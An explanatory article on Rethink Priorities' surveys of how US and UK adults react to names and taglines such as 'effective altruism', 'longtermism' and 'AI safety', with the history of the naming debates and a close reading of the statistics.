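# Rethink Priorities' surveys of how the public reacts to names such as "effective altruism", "longtermism" and "AI safety"

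## How the names were chosen before the public was surveyed, 2011 to 2023

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises charities and funders, many of them in or near the effective altruism movement. Since 2024 its survey team has published experiments in which adults in the United States and the United Kingdom rate names such as "effective altruism", "longtermism" and "AI safety". People who work under those names had already argued about them for years, in the team's words "almost entirely in the absence of empirical data".

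Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and act on them. In its first years it mostly meant giving to charities that fight global poverty. Many members later turned to existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers the risk of any worldwide disaster, whether or not it could end humanity. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It is one reason to care about existential risk, though not the only one, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

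Message testing means showing different wordings to survey respondents and comparing their reactions. *An Effective Altruist Message Test*, a small experiment from outside Rethink Priorities, is a simple example. Some respondents read that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for $3,500, some read a short version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we have a duty to help, and others read that giving is an opportunity. A control group read none of these. The experimenter then asked respondents how much they planned to donate and how interested they were in effective altruism. If respondents are assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups larger than sampling noise is due to the message.

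Online samples rarely match the national population, so researchers weight them. If 60% of respondents have a degree but only 35% of the population does, each graduate's answer counts for 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58 of an answer, and each non-graduate's for 0.65/0.40, or about 1.63. Rethink Priorities has weighted its US samples this way on age, region, education, race, sex, income, party and whether people live in a city, a suburb or the country. Weighting can't correct for a difference that the researchers didn't measure. For instance, if people who take online surveys are unusually curious about new ideas, the weighted sample will still overrepresent curious people.

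### The vote of 2011

In 2011 two small groups in Oxford needed a shared name because they planned to register as a single charity, which would let them take on paid staff. Giving What We Can focused on charitable giving, and 80,000 Hours, which had soft-launched that February, focused on how to use a career to do good. They also lacked a good word for the people who joined them. According to William MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014), the usual term was the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill, a philosopher and then managing director of Giving What We Can, complained in an email to colleagues that October that "do-gooder" was the current term, "and it sucks".

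The directors of the two groups decided to choose the name by vote. A colleague sorted the suggestions into three lists: a kind of person (altruist, utilitarian, humanist, "benetarian"), a quality (hardcore, rational, evidence-based, effective) and a kind of body (alliance, centre, network). Voters were to combine words from these lists into names they liked. To avoid steering them, he gave an example made of words nobody had proposed, "Good Maximisation Group". The shortlist of 5 December held fifteen names, including Effective Utilitarian Community, Rational Altruist Network, Evidence-based Charity Association and Big Visions Network. MacAskill names seventeen voters and thinks the list is complete. Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won by what he calls "quite a clear margin". He had pushed for "effective altruism", while others preferred "rational" or "strategic" altruism, but nobody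 felt strongly.

These people didn't think they were naming a movement. MacAskill recalls that the Centre was to have no public presence at all and exist only as a legal entity, and that he thought effective altruism too abstract an idea to catch on. It caught on anyway. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* could still list eight names in use, and Kaufman leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving", the second of which Rethink Priorities would test twelve years later. By February 2013 he noted that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism". MacAskill gives much of the credit for fixing the term to a TED talk by Singer, which went online that May. (The words themselves are older. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and readers of MacAskill's history dug up a wiki page called EffectiveAltruism from January 2003.)

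### A weak and a strong longtermism

MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, this time choosing a word for the public. Until then people had talked of "x-risk reduction", which he found cumbersome and a double negative. He also thought listeners took it to cover only extinction. His first definition of longtermism was demanding, stating that what matters most about our actions today is how they affect the very long-run future.

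In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) revised his definition. He now used "longtermism" for a weaker view, that of someone particularly concerned that the long run goes well, and called his original claim "strong longtermism". He did this partly because of how he expected people to react. He guessed that the weak view would appeal to most people, including policymakers and business leaders, whereas even proponents of the strong view find it unintuitive. He also thought that wide acceptance of the weak view would achieve most of what he wanted. His model was environmentalism, since environmentalists hold that protecting the environment is important without holding that it always comes first. In the wording he settled on in 2021, concern for the long run is "a key moral priority" under the weak view and "the key moral priority" under the strong one.

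MacAskill had a little data. He and Aron Vallinder had surveyed Americans with university degrees on whether people in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today, and he read the answers as showing that the idea had broad appeal. A reader who had run a similar survey with quite different results explained why the question would overstate support. Few people like to say outright that some human beings matter less than others, and respondents tend to agree with statements they have never thought about before. MacAskill accepted that the figure was probably inflated, but replied that endorsement of the statement was still the right thing to measure when choosing a definition.

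In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill describes defining the term as "engineering". He wants the definition to fit what people in the movement actually do and to give the concept as much public value as possible.

### The case for other names

By 2021 some insiders thought "effective altruism", the name that had won in 2011, put people off. Jonas Vollmer, who ran the grantmaker EA Funds, argued that calling yourself an altruist amounts to claiming moral superiority, and that "effective" sounds arrogant to professionals in the same line of work. During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials had asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. He also thought the name sounded more like an identity than a set of ideas. At a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders, about half the participants said they did not identify as effective altruists, though Vollmer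 doubted that terminology was the main cause. He suggested "global priorities community" as a possible replacement. Critics answered that this would attract people who want power, and that a "global priorities" conference run by students would look self-important.

Vollmer said that he was relying on intuition and anecdote and would trust well-run surveys more. A supporter added that the movement could not settle the question by discussing it, because everyone in the discussion had joined under the old name and the people it had repelled were absent. A vote among members would leave out the same people.

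Scott Alexander (2022) shared most longtermists' practical aims but criticised the term "longtermism" in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. With AI possibly that close, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know", and it seemed perverse to open instead with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. He also doubted that longtermism often changes what anyone should do. In his example, a donor can lift one billion people out of poverty for certain, or take a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are equivalent to saving 100 million lives (1 billion × 0.1 and 10 billion × 0.01), and only a concern for future generations favours preventing the war. But Alexander had to contrive the numbers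 to get that result, and he thought real donors almost never face such a choice. He thought philosophers whose motive is longtermist should say so, but for everyone else he preferred to talk about existential risk.

In *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting*, an issue of their newsletter on longtermism, Van der Merwe and Stafforini granted that the worry was valid. Another response was that Alexander's alternative, "existential risk", was an odd choice because it is itself defined by humanity's long-term potential. Someone who wants to talk about dying soon should arguably avoid both terms.

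*Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, from August 2022, applied Alexander's argument to the older name. Its author, a co-founder of the EA chapter at Microsoft, argued that wanting yourself and your family to survive isn't altruism in any ordinary sense. The author thought the name therefore loses both people who fear extinction but have no interest in moral philosophy and people who want to help the poor but find a movement preoccupied with AI. The author had pitched effective altruism to colleagues by describing cheap, proven ways to save lives, and worried that they would look the movement up later and feel duped. The author suggested either a new umbrella name, as when Google put itself under a parent company called Alphabet, or a separate movement against extinction risk.

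A commenter replied that if the risk from AI this century is 10%, the safety field cuts it by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work, then that researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. By this estimate, the researcher's work is worth about 7,000 lives in expectation, but next to nothing to someone who cares only about their own life. The author agreed about careers but not about public support, arguing that voters will back defences against pandemics because they are afraid of pandemics.

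Claire Zabel had more influence over the outcome than most of these writers, since she led the team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, that paid for recruiting longtermists. In an essay published in June 2023, she argued that recruitment should lean more on existential risk and the arrival of transformative technology, and less on effective altruism and longtermism, though she said she did not want to abolish either term. She imagined her colleagues waking up with no memory of how they had come to the subject, then being told that such risks might be near. She thought they would not decide that the best way to find help was to teach people a philosophy of altruism first. She also gave the best evidence against her own view, that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on these risks had come in through effective altruism.

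In spring 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger convened a working group that included Zabel, MacAskill and senior staff of CEA and 80,000 Hours. Eight people filled in an anonymous survey at the end. None rated the proposal to "taboo" the term "effective altruism" above 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral. Three of the eight would have taken "EA" out of the name of the movement's online forum. Nearly all wanted to shift outreach towards particular causes. On a scale where 5 was the status quo and 10 was causes only, all but one answered between 6 and 8. The group had gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected the movement's reputation, but, as in 2011, only a handful of insiders voted.

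### Tests that outsiders could not see

Some private data existed by then. In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill gave the earliest public account found of Rethink Priorities' tests of this vocabulary. He reported that the "educated general public" reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk, and less well to AI risk. Three messages did best. The first was that the Covid-19 pandemic shows we must prepare for other threats to humanity's long-term future. The second was that the odds of your children or grandchildren facing some such threat are uncomfortably high, even if each threat is unlikely in any one year. The third was about securing a good future for our children's children and the generations after them. Among terms for risk, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, a fair amount ahead of "existential risk".

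MacAskill took this as a reason to doubt that "existential risk" was the better opening. A reader objected that no such results were on Rethink Priorities' website, and that the first two messages were far more about risk than about longtermism, so the findings if anything favoured Alexander. That seems broadly right. Even the third message looks only a few generations ahead, far short of the year 30,000. The ranking of terms doesn't help MacAskill much either, because "long-term risk" is not "longtermism", for which he gave no score. He gave no sample size, question wording or margin for anything else. His evidence on AI was weaker still, as he acknowledged. The tests had included no message about AI, only a question on how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last.

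Rethink Priorities later confirmed that the tests were its own, in *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, an appeal for funds from around the end of 2023. David Moss then led a survey team of two behavioural scientists, Willem Sleegers and Jamie Elsey. In less than two years the team had completed over 40 substantial projects for clients such as Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours. More than 80% of its projects were private commissions, most of which it could not share. One commenter wondered whether organisations avoided public tests because focus-grouping a message looks inauthentic. Moss said the reason was a lack of funding, since a test of one advertisement has an obvious buyer, but nobody pays to test the words "effective altruism" because the results are of some use to everybody. Donors and then Open Philanthropy funded the work, which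 led to the pilot studies of 2024.

*Longtermism summary*, an undated Rethink Priorities note signed "DM", also describes some of the private work. It reports pilot data from a series of studies on how an unnamed organisation might best promote longtermism. It is unclear whether these are the tests MacAskill had seen. A small sample of respondents read two short arguments. On average they agreed with the one that gave priority to people who are alive and suffering now. The longtermist argument ended by ranking the far future as "much more important than anything else", so it presented strong longtermism, the version MacAskill had decided in 2019 not to lead with. Answers to it clustered around the midpoint of the scale, which the note suggests may be because people were unsure what to make of it.

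### The charge of manipulation

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became a critic, argued in the magazine Salon that the movement picks its words to sell a worldview that most people would reject if they saw the whole of it (*Selling "longtermism"*, 2022). Torres cited the 2011 vote and the 2019 definition as evidence, saying that MacAskill leaned towards the strong view but promoted the weak one "essentially, for marketing reasons". Torres also noted that MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, barely mentions the vast populations of digital people that figure in his academic work. MacAskill had told a questioner on Reddit that he ran out of space, but Torres guessed that he feared the idea would sound too strange. Torres proposed "potentialism" as a more honest, less catchy name for a view about fulfilling humanity's potential in the cosmos.

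The vote is poor evidence for this, because the voters expected the name to stay on legal documents. The definition is better evidence, because MacAskill's reasons for it included public appeal. But he had published those reasons, and in his reply to Alexander he added one unrelated to marketing, which was that the weak claim is more likely to be true and in practice mostly recommends the same actions. He also wrote there that he gets nervous about promoting anything other than what "we fundamentally believe or care about", but then allowed for "a weaker version" of it, which is what Torres complains about.

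Without naming Torres, Rethink Priorities answered the general charge in a footnote to its 2024 report. It wrote that advocates should not mould their outreach to what people like and "disguise their true beliefs". In its view, the purpose of testing is to get core principles across in words that people can follow and that don't repel them needlessly. In *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) described how a client can first draw up phrases that it considers accurate, then use the survey only to help choose among them. He argued that when two phrases are equally accurate, people's preference for one is a reason to use it.

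That is a fair defence of testing a tagline, but it covers omission less well. The weak definition of longtermism is accurate too, and someone can read it, like it and never learn that its author also takes the strong one seriously. Ratings of how much people like a phrase will not detect this. Researchers would have to ask respondents afterwards what they think longtermists believe. The footnote also binds only Rethink Priorities, whose clients decide what to do with results that outsiders mostly cannot see. Critics are not the only people with this worry. In the 2023 working group, six of the eight members agreed that a significant share of the movement's outreach problematically understates how far concern about existential risk motivates it.

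## The 2024 pilot studies of movement names

Organisations began to abandon the word "longtermism" before anyone had published a test of it. Tom Barnes listed some of the changes in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building", and the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of this. A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that its own change of wording had a different motive, since many donors want to prevent catastrophes for the sake of people alive today. David Moss of Rethink Priorities thought it very uncertain whether the new words were better for public relations at all. He knew of no empirical work that addressed the question directly and was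 looking for money to do some.

### Who paid for the tests

The studies would be of some use to many organisations, but no single one would pay for them, which Moss called a "coordination problem". So the team appealed for funds on Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public. *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc* said that the results might affect decisions as large as whether to stop promoting "effective altruism", or as small as how someone introduces a new programme. The minimum amount would let the team run and publish one study, and the maximum would let it run several with different designs.

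Moss's Manifund account shows five donations, of $16,650, $5,000, $5,000, $100 and $10, totalling $26,760. One donor, Peter Wildeford, was in charge of the team and said he wanted to commit his own money. Open Philanthropy added $88,240 in April 2024, according to the copy of its grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. This brought the total to $115,000. The grant came from the programme area called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so the main funder had already made one of the naming choices that the studies were meant to inform.

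Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave everything left in his Manifund budget, but worried that people would use the results "too conclusively" and that nobody would update them much. In its appeal, the team had named the same danger and promised to state how large and how uncertain each effect was, and to repeat the studies with other designs if it had the money. The team also worried that decision-makers would ignore the results, or that all the messages would do equally well. It considered the second outcome only a partial failure, since people could then stop arguing about wording.

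The first report covered three pilot studies. Study 1 compared milder and more alarming descriptions of causes such as AI risk without naming the causes, and Studies 2 and 3 tested the names.

### Nine names in the United States

A person who gives "longtermism" a low rating may dislike the word, the idea or both. To separate these, Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups in Study 2. The first group (690 people) saw only the names, the second (696) saw only descriptions, and the third (710) saw both. All three used a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". Rethink Priorities told the first group that they did not need to have heard of the names, and asked them to judge only the names, without looking anything up.

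| Name | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism | A movement to find the best ways to help others, often by researching charities and careers |
| Effective giving | A movement to use evidence and reason to donate where money does most |
| High impact giving | Same description as effective giving |
| Existential risk reduction | A field that tries to reduce threats to civilisation such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology |
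| Global catastrophic risk reduction | Same description as existential risk reduction |
| Existential security | A field that tries to reduce such threats so that the risk to humanity becomes and stays very low |
| Global priorities research | A field that looks for humanity's most pressing problems and the best ways to address them |
| Longtermism | The view that we should make it a key moral priority to improve a future that may be "hundreds or thousands of years away" |
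| Positive action | A movement that encourages people to improve the world in whatever concrete ways make sense to them |

"Positive action" served as a rough control. The team wanted a pleasant, generic name that few people would object to, so that scoring close to it would suggest a real name was doing well. A reader pointed out that the study had no comparable control at the low end and proposed adding a mediocre name, such as "Effective Lawnmowing". Moss agreed that such a comparison would help.

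Respondents who saw descriptions rated only five items each, partly to avoid tiring them and partly to keep near-duplicates apart. In the group that saw both names and descriptions, each item received about 394 ratings on average (710 × 5 ÷ 9), so comparisons between items there rest on fewer people than the full group of 710.

Most of the names scored much lower alone than with a description, apparently because more people stayed neutral when they saw only a name. They probably couldn't tell what it meant. People liked "positive action", "effective giving" and "high impact giving" about as much with or without a description, perhaps because these names have a more obvious meaning or just sound nice.

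Among bare names, the two giving names did well, "global catastrophic risk reduction" came just below them, and "existential security" did rather poorly. When respondents could read descriptions, the other ideas gained and the giving names fell behind. The first group's answers are therefore more relevant to a charity choosing a name for a banner, and the third group's are more relevant to one that will always print an explanatory sentence under its name.

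"Longtermism" came last in all three groups, even when respondents saw a description that might have helped with an unfamiliar word. When then asked for their most and least preferred items, respondents chose "longtermism" most often as least preferred and least often as most preferred. Among those who saw its description, younger respondents liked it more than older ones did, but it still did poorly with them. The youngest and oldest age brackets contained few people.

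### Seven items in the United Kingdom

Study 3 tested whether people prefer specific causes to general ideas. About 1,200 UK adults rated seven items, each presented with its name and description. Four came from the American study: effective altruism, effective giving, global catastrophic risk reduction and longtermism. The other three were AI safety, pandemic preparedness and, as a more traditional cause for comparison, climate change action. Rethink Priorities weighted the sample on age, region, education, ethnicity, sex and reported vote in the 2024 general election.

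"AI safety" had the highest mean rating of those Moss reported, 6.00, with "global catastrophic risk reduction" at 5.95 and "pandemic preparedness" about level with them. "Effective altruism" and "climate change action" were a little lower, close to "effective giving" at 5.65. "Longtermism" was the least liked item, far behind at 4.75, but this is above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average British respondent still leaned slightly towards liking it.

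Global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad idea, did as well as the two most popular specific causes, so it would also be wrong to conclude that specific causes beat broad ideas. An automatically generated summary below the report included that conclusion, and Moss corrected it.

The descriptions weren't equally mild, however. Respondents read that AI safety means "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". This was the milder of Study 1's two descriptions of AI work; the other mentioned human extinction. The descriptions of pandemic preparedness and climate change action were also the milder versions from Study 1, with at most a small change. The description of longtermism still mentioned thousands of years. Some of the 1.25-point gap between "AI safety" and "longtermism" may therefore come from describing AI safety mildly and longtermism in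 more demanding terms.

The survey also asked respondents which one of the seven topics they would most like to learn more about (see the market page *Would a larger share of the UK public be interested in learning*). Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind, and longtermism was last again. Pandemic preparedness did fairly badly, although people liked it. Rethink Priorities suggested that after Covid-19 people may feel they know enough about pandemics. Another possible reason is that respondents could choose only one topic, and some who were curious about pandemics may have picked global catastrophic risk reduction because its description lists pandemics as the first threat.

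### How big is a gap of 1.25 points?

One reader of the report asked how to interpret differences like these. A gap of 0.8 points is huge if nearly everyone answers 5 or 6, but not that big if answers are spread over the whole scale. Moss recommended looking at the data in several ways, including the probability of superiority, which is the estimated chance that a person rates one item above another. A value of 50% means that neither item has an advantage. The chance of rating "AI safety" higher was about 78% against "longtermism", 61% against "effective giving" and only about 51% against "global catastrophic risk reduction".

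A rough calculation illustrates how these percentages relate to the means, though Rethink Priorities did not use this method. It takes each respondent's rating of one item minus their rating of the other. If these differences are normally distributed with mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, the probability of superiority is Φ(*d*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

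For "AI safety" and "longtermism", *d* is 6.00 − 4.75 = 1.25. Because Φ(0.77) is about 0.78, *s* must be about 1.25/0.77, or 1.6 points. If the spread is the same for "AI safety" and "effective giving", where *d* is 0.35, the formula gives Φ(0.35/1.6) = Φ(0.22), or about 59%, compared with the reported 61%. The same spread gives about 71% for "effective giving" over "longtermism", and Rethink Priorities estimated around 70%. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because real ratings are whole numbers that often tie and the spread can vary between pairs.

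The same spread gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. With 1,200 respondents, the standard error of an average difference is about 1.6/√1200, or 0.05 points, so the 95% margin is roughly ±0.09 points, and somewhat wider after weighting. The 0.05-point lead of "AI safety" over "global catastrophic risk reduction" is within that margin, while its 0.35-point lead over "effective giving" is well outside it. Rethink Priorities warned that the pilots could reliably detect only fairly large differences, especially when comparing demographic groups, which are much smaller than the whole sample.

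Someone who gives "AI safety" a 7 and "longtermism" a 6 counts towards the 78% just as much as someone who gives them a 7 and a 1, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% of people reject longtermism or would refuse to support it.

### Six bets on the results

Survey results often look obvious in hindsight, so Moss opened six markets on Manifold to check whether people could predict these. Manifold is a website where users bet play money on questions, and the price of an answer works as a probability. The table gives the predictions as Rethink Priorities reported them.

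| Question | Market's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK: like "effective giving" or "AI safety" more? | Effective giving, 72% | AI safety |
| UK: like "effective altruism" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Effective altruism, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| UK: learn about "AI safety" or "pandemic preparedness"? | Pandemic preparedness, 67% | AI safety |
| UK: like "effective giving" or "pandemic preparedness" more? | Effective giving, 62% | Pandemic preparedness |
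| US: like the term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Global catastrophic risk reduction, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| US: like the term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" more? | Existential risk reduction, 70% | Existential risk reduction |

The markets' favourites won in two of the six comparisons. If the markets' probabilities had been accurate, about four should have won, since the favourites' probabilities add up to 4.05. But the four misses aren't independent. In three of them, traders seem to have made the same mistake of expecting altruism or giving to be more popular than work on risks. One trader explained their bet on *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?* by saying that the description of AI safety did not mention job security and "sounds like pumping more money into AI". That market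 had 33 traders, and the one on *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* had 13.

How Rethink Priorities chose the questions is a bigger problem. It already had the results, and it opened markets only on differences it knew were statistically significant, to avoid arguments about how to settle a near tie. This left out pairs such as "AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", where a trader who said 50% would have been about right. Because it knew the answers, it could also have favoured surprising ones, perhaps without meaning to. There was no market on whether British respondents would prefer "AI safety" to "longtermism", which might have been an easy win for the traders. We therefore can't infer from a score of two out of six how often people misjudge the public in general. The score does show that several of the results weren't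 obvious beforehand to people willing to bet on them. Rethink Priorities suggested that opening markets on more questions before seeing any data would be a stronger test.

### From "least liked" to "drop the word"

Based on Study 3, Rethink Priorities suggested that, since much longtermist work is about AI and pandemics, it might be better to promote those causes directly, or as part of reducing catastrophic risk, than through longtermism. It also asked readers not to update too strongly until it had replicated the results with more wordings. Moss was firmer in a later comment, calling longtermism "distinctively unpopular as a framing". The ranking looks solid, since "longtermism" came last in two countries and in every form the team tried, but it is harder to say whether anyone should stop using the word.

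Each respondent rated several items, which is called a within-subjects design. It needs fewer people because each person serves as their own point of comparison, but Moss noted that it also encourages respondents to judge the items against each other. Outside a survey, people usually meet one name at a time. Someone who has just read about preventing nuclear war may find a sentence about the distant future weak, though they would have found it reasonable on its own. In a between-subjects design, each person would see only one name and say whether they were interested. Study 2 used random groups to compare names with descriptions, but people within each group still rated several items. Given how consistent the ranking was, I expect a between-subjects test would be more likely to shrink the gap than reverse it.

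Another difficulty is that the description of longtermism was, as Moss pointed out, more abstract than the description of catastrophic risk reduction, which listed concrete threats. It also said that the effects might be "hundreds or thousands of years away". A gentler description might have scored better, but the timescale is part of what longtermists believe, so leaving it out would tell people less. The description can't be the whole explanation, because the group that saw only names still put "longtermism" last. Moss suggested that the word may be unclear, or may sound like an ideology because it ends in "-ism". The description may have a separate problem, but testing a single description can't show how much of that problem comes from the idea itself.

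Liking a name is also different from joining a movement. The pilots' closest measure of behaviour was the question about learning more, and "longtermism" did worse there too. But a movement can grow by strongly attracting a small number of people, and we can learn little about them from an average over 1,200 adults. Rethink Priorities planned to show people realistic advertisements with one wording each and measure, for example, whether they wanted to sign up for a mailing list.

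A poor score for the name doesn't show that longtermist arguments fail to persuade, either. In the private tests that MacAskill reported in 2022, a message about securing a good future for our children's children was among the three best. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested philosophical arguments for longtermism in three preregistered studies and found the effect stated in their title, *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*. Studies of arguments are weaker without a comparison group, as a commenter on *The long term future an attitude survey* explained. That survey's respondents had read two articles favourable to longtermism before they answered, so their agreement might have been temporary and not reflect what people ordinarily think.

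"Longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" don't mean the same thing. Barnes compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, after which humanity recovers, with one that kills everyone. Many longtermists consider the second vastly worse, but "global catastrophic risk" covers both. Preventing catastrophes also doesn't determine whether humanity achieves 1% of its potential or 99%. Barnes thought that changing the word for public relations alone, while keeping the old motive, "feels somewhat deceptive". A commenter who worked on technical AI safety replied that they weren't a longtermist, and that talking about catastrophic risk included people like them. The more popular name is accurate for a group that works on pandemics or AI, but a group that studies other ways to improve the far future would misdescribe its work by adopting it.

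## Testing website wording, and a name that became political, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 pilots compared names. Rethink Priorities also tested American adults' reactions to several phrases that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was considering using beside the name "effective altruism" on effectivealtruism.org. It published the results in October 2025.

### "Do the most good" against "do good better"

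In the first study, 1,453 people rated short taglines, full sentences and nouns. Rethink Priorities weighted the sample to match the US adult population. Respondents imagined seeing each item on a website and rated how much it made them want to learn more about effective altruism. They also rated how much each tagline and sentence sounded like something they would support. Both scales ran from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"), and everyone rated every item, in random order.

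The nouns filled the gap in "Effective altruism is a [noun] dedicated to doing the most good". "Philosophy" and "movement" made people most curious, ahead of options such as "project" and "research field", but the differences were small. Among the sentences, "Find the most effective ways to do good with your time ..." was one of the two that did best on both questions. "Ways to use your career and donations to maximize your impact" did worst. Moss and his colleagues pointed out that it was the only sentence that didn't mention time or money. But it also used "maximize your impact" where the better sentence used "do good", and the study can't show which difference put people off.

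The taglines produced the main finding. Those containing "do good better" or "doing good better" scored consistently lower on both questions. *Doing Good Better* is the title of MacAskill's 2015 book introducing effective altruism, and he answered the results with a crying emoji, followed by thanks for the analysis. The researchers had noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, however, and the taglines differed from one another in other ways too. So they ran a second study with 1,006 US adults and two matched pairs:

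| "Most good" version | "Good better" version |
|---|---|
| An evidence based way to do the most good | An evidence based way to do good better |
| A framework for doing the most good | A framework for doing good better |

The "most good" version did better in both pairs and on both questions. The team did not weight this sample because it wanted to test whether the phrase made a difference, rather than estimate how the whole country would score it.

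Moss and his colleagues called the gap "quite considerable", but they showed its size only in charts. By a rough calculation, any gap above about 0.15 points would be statistically significant. This assumes that each respondent saw only one version of a pair, so that about 503 people rated each, and that answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference is then 1.2 × √(2/503), or about 0.08 points. If respondents rated both versions, the study could probably detect even smaller gaps. The gap's consistency is therefore good evidence that "the most good" does better with strangers, but doesn't by itself show that the advantage is large.

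The studies also don't show why the phrase did worse. Ben Stewart, a commenter, guessed that "doing good better" implies criticism of the good the reader already does, whereas "do the most good" prompts the reader to imagine what that might be. He admitted he couldn't have predicted the result. The reason may also be that "good better" is clumsy English. The team had set out to help CEA choose, and hadn't varied the wording systematically enough to distinguish between explanations like these.

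It recommended using phrases other than "doing good better" but did not report which ones CEA adopted. One reader forwarded the results to his organisation's marketing team the same day.

### Short-term appeal, and appeal to whom

David Manheim, another commenter, doubted that short-term approval was the right thing to optimise. He argued that effective altruism asks people to change how they think about life and charity, and that selecting messages for one quality tends to sacrifice others. Moss agreed that accuracy and long-term engagement matter, but thought that a website tagline mostly determines whether a visitor keeps reading, and so learns what effective altruism is from the rest of the site. He added that an unappealing message may just be confusing, with no long-term benefit, and that anyone who suspects a hidden trade-off should want more research into how people respond.

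This reply seems right for a website, but it is less convincing for an advertisement or a headline, where the tagline may be all that most people read. It also depends on people who arrive through a more appealing phrase staying as long as the others, which neither study measured. Researchers could test this by showing visitors different taglines at random and counting how many from each group are still involved a year later.

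Manheim accepted the reply as reasonable, but he had argued for years that "the most good" is the wrong goal, so he considered the winning phrase worse however many people liked it. He disputed Moss's claim that "the most good you can do" was at least as accurate as "doing good better". The two phrases set different standards. A donor who moves from an average charity to one that does ten times as much good has done good better, but may still be far from doing the most good. More survey data can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what effective altruists should aim for.

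A commenter called Kestrel also found "doing good better" uninspiring, but remembered it as partly a safeguard. A modest slogan might restrain committed members, who sometimes maximise at the expense of their health or their other moral commitments, then burn out and quit. Kestrel concluded that the movement should use different language for recruiting than for talking to its own members. This is sensible, although members also read the public website. Whether a slogan affects burnout is an empirical question, but researchers would have to study members to answer it, because strangers' ratings of taglines can't. How much burnout to accept in exchange for more recruits is again a question of values.

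Vasco Grilo asked whether the whole US public was the right audience, since people who get involved have tended to be younger, richer and better educated. Moss replied that it is often best to sample everyone and then look at subgroups. In the second study he found no significant sign that the effect of "doing good better" varied with age, sex or whether the respondent was a student. Education and income remained unexamined, though he offered to look at them in the first study if there was enough interest.

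A finding of "no significant difference" between subgroups is also weak evidence in a sample of this size. If the overall effect has a standard error of *s*, the effect within each half of the sample has a standard error of about *s*√2, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2*s*. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect a subgroup difference as large as the overall effect as it needs to detect the effect itself, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half that size. The phrase might do somewhat better or worse with graduates without this study detecting it.

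Another result from the first study is a better reply to Grilo. How much respondents focused on effectiveness had no significant relationship with which nouns, taglines or sentences they preferred. People who already care about effectiveness are the most likely to join, so any special appeal that "doing good better" had for the movement's natural audience should have shown up there. Still, if CEA defines its audience by who has joined in the past, it will tend to attract the same kinds of people. Whether it should want that depends partly on what kind of movement it hopes to build.

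### How few people knew the name

Almost none of the people in these studies can have known much about effective altruism. In 2023 the pollster YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it, based on a sample of 1,000. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, Rethink Priorities called this "exceptionally unlikely to be true". Respondents don't like to look ignorant, and many recognise the words "effective" and "altruism" and assume they know the phrase.

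Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who say they have heard of effective altruism to explain it. It counts an answer under its "permissive" standard if the person alludes to some core idea, and under its "stringent" standard only if the reference is unambiguous. Copied definitions don't count. The estimates for US adults are far below the claims:

| Survey | Claim to have heard of it | Permissive | Stringent |
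|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, 6,130 people | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| February to April 2025, about 5,600 people | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The decline in the numbers from row to row may not mean that people forgot. Rethink Priorities described the 2023 results as roughly in line with those of 2022 and warned that small changes are hard to measure when so few people qualify.

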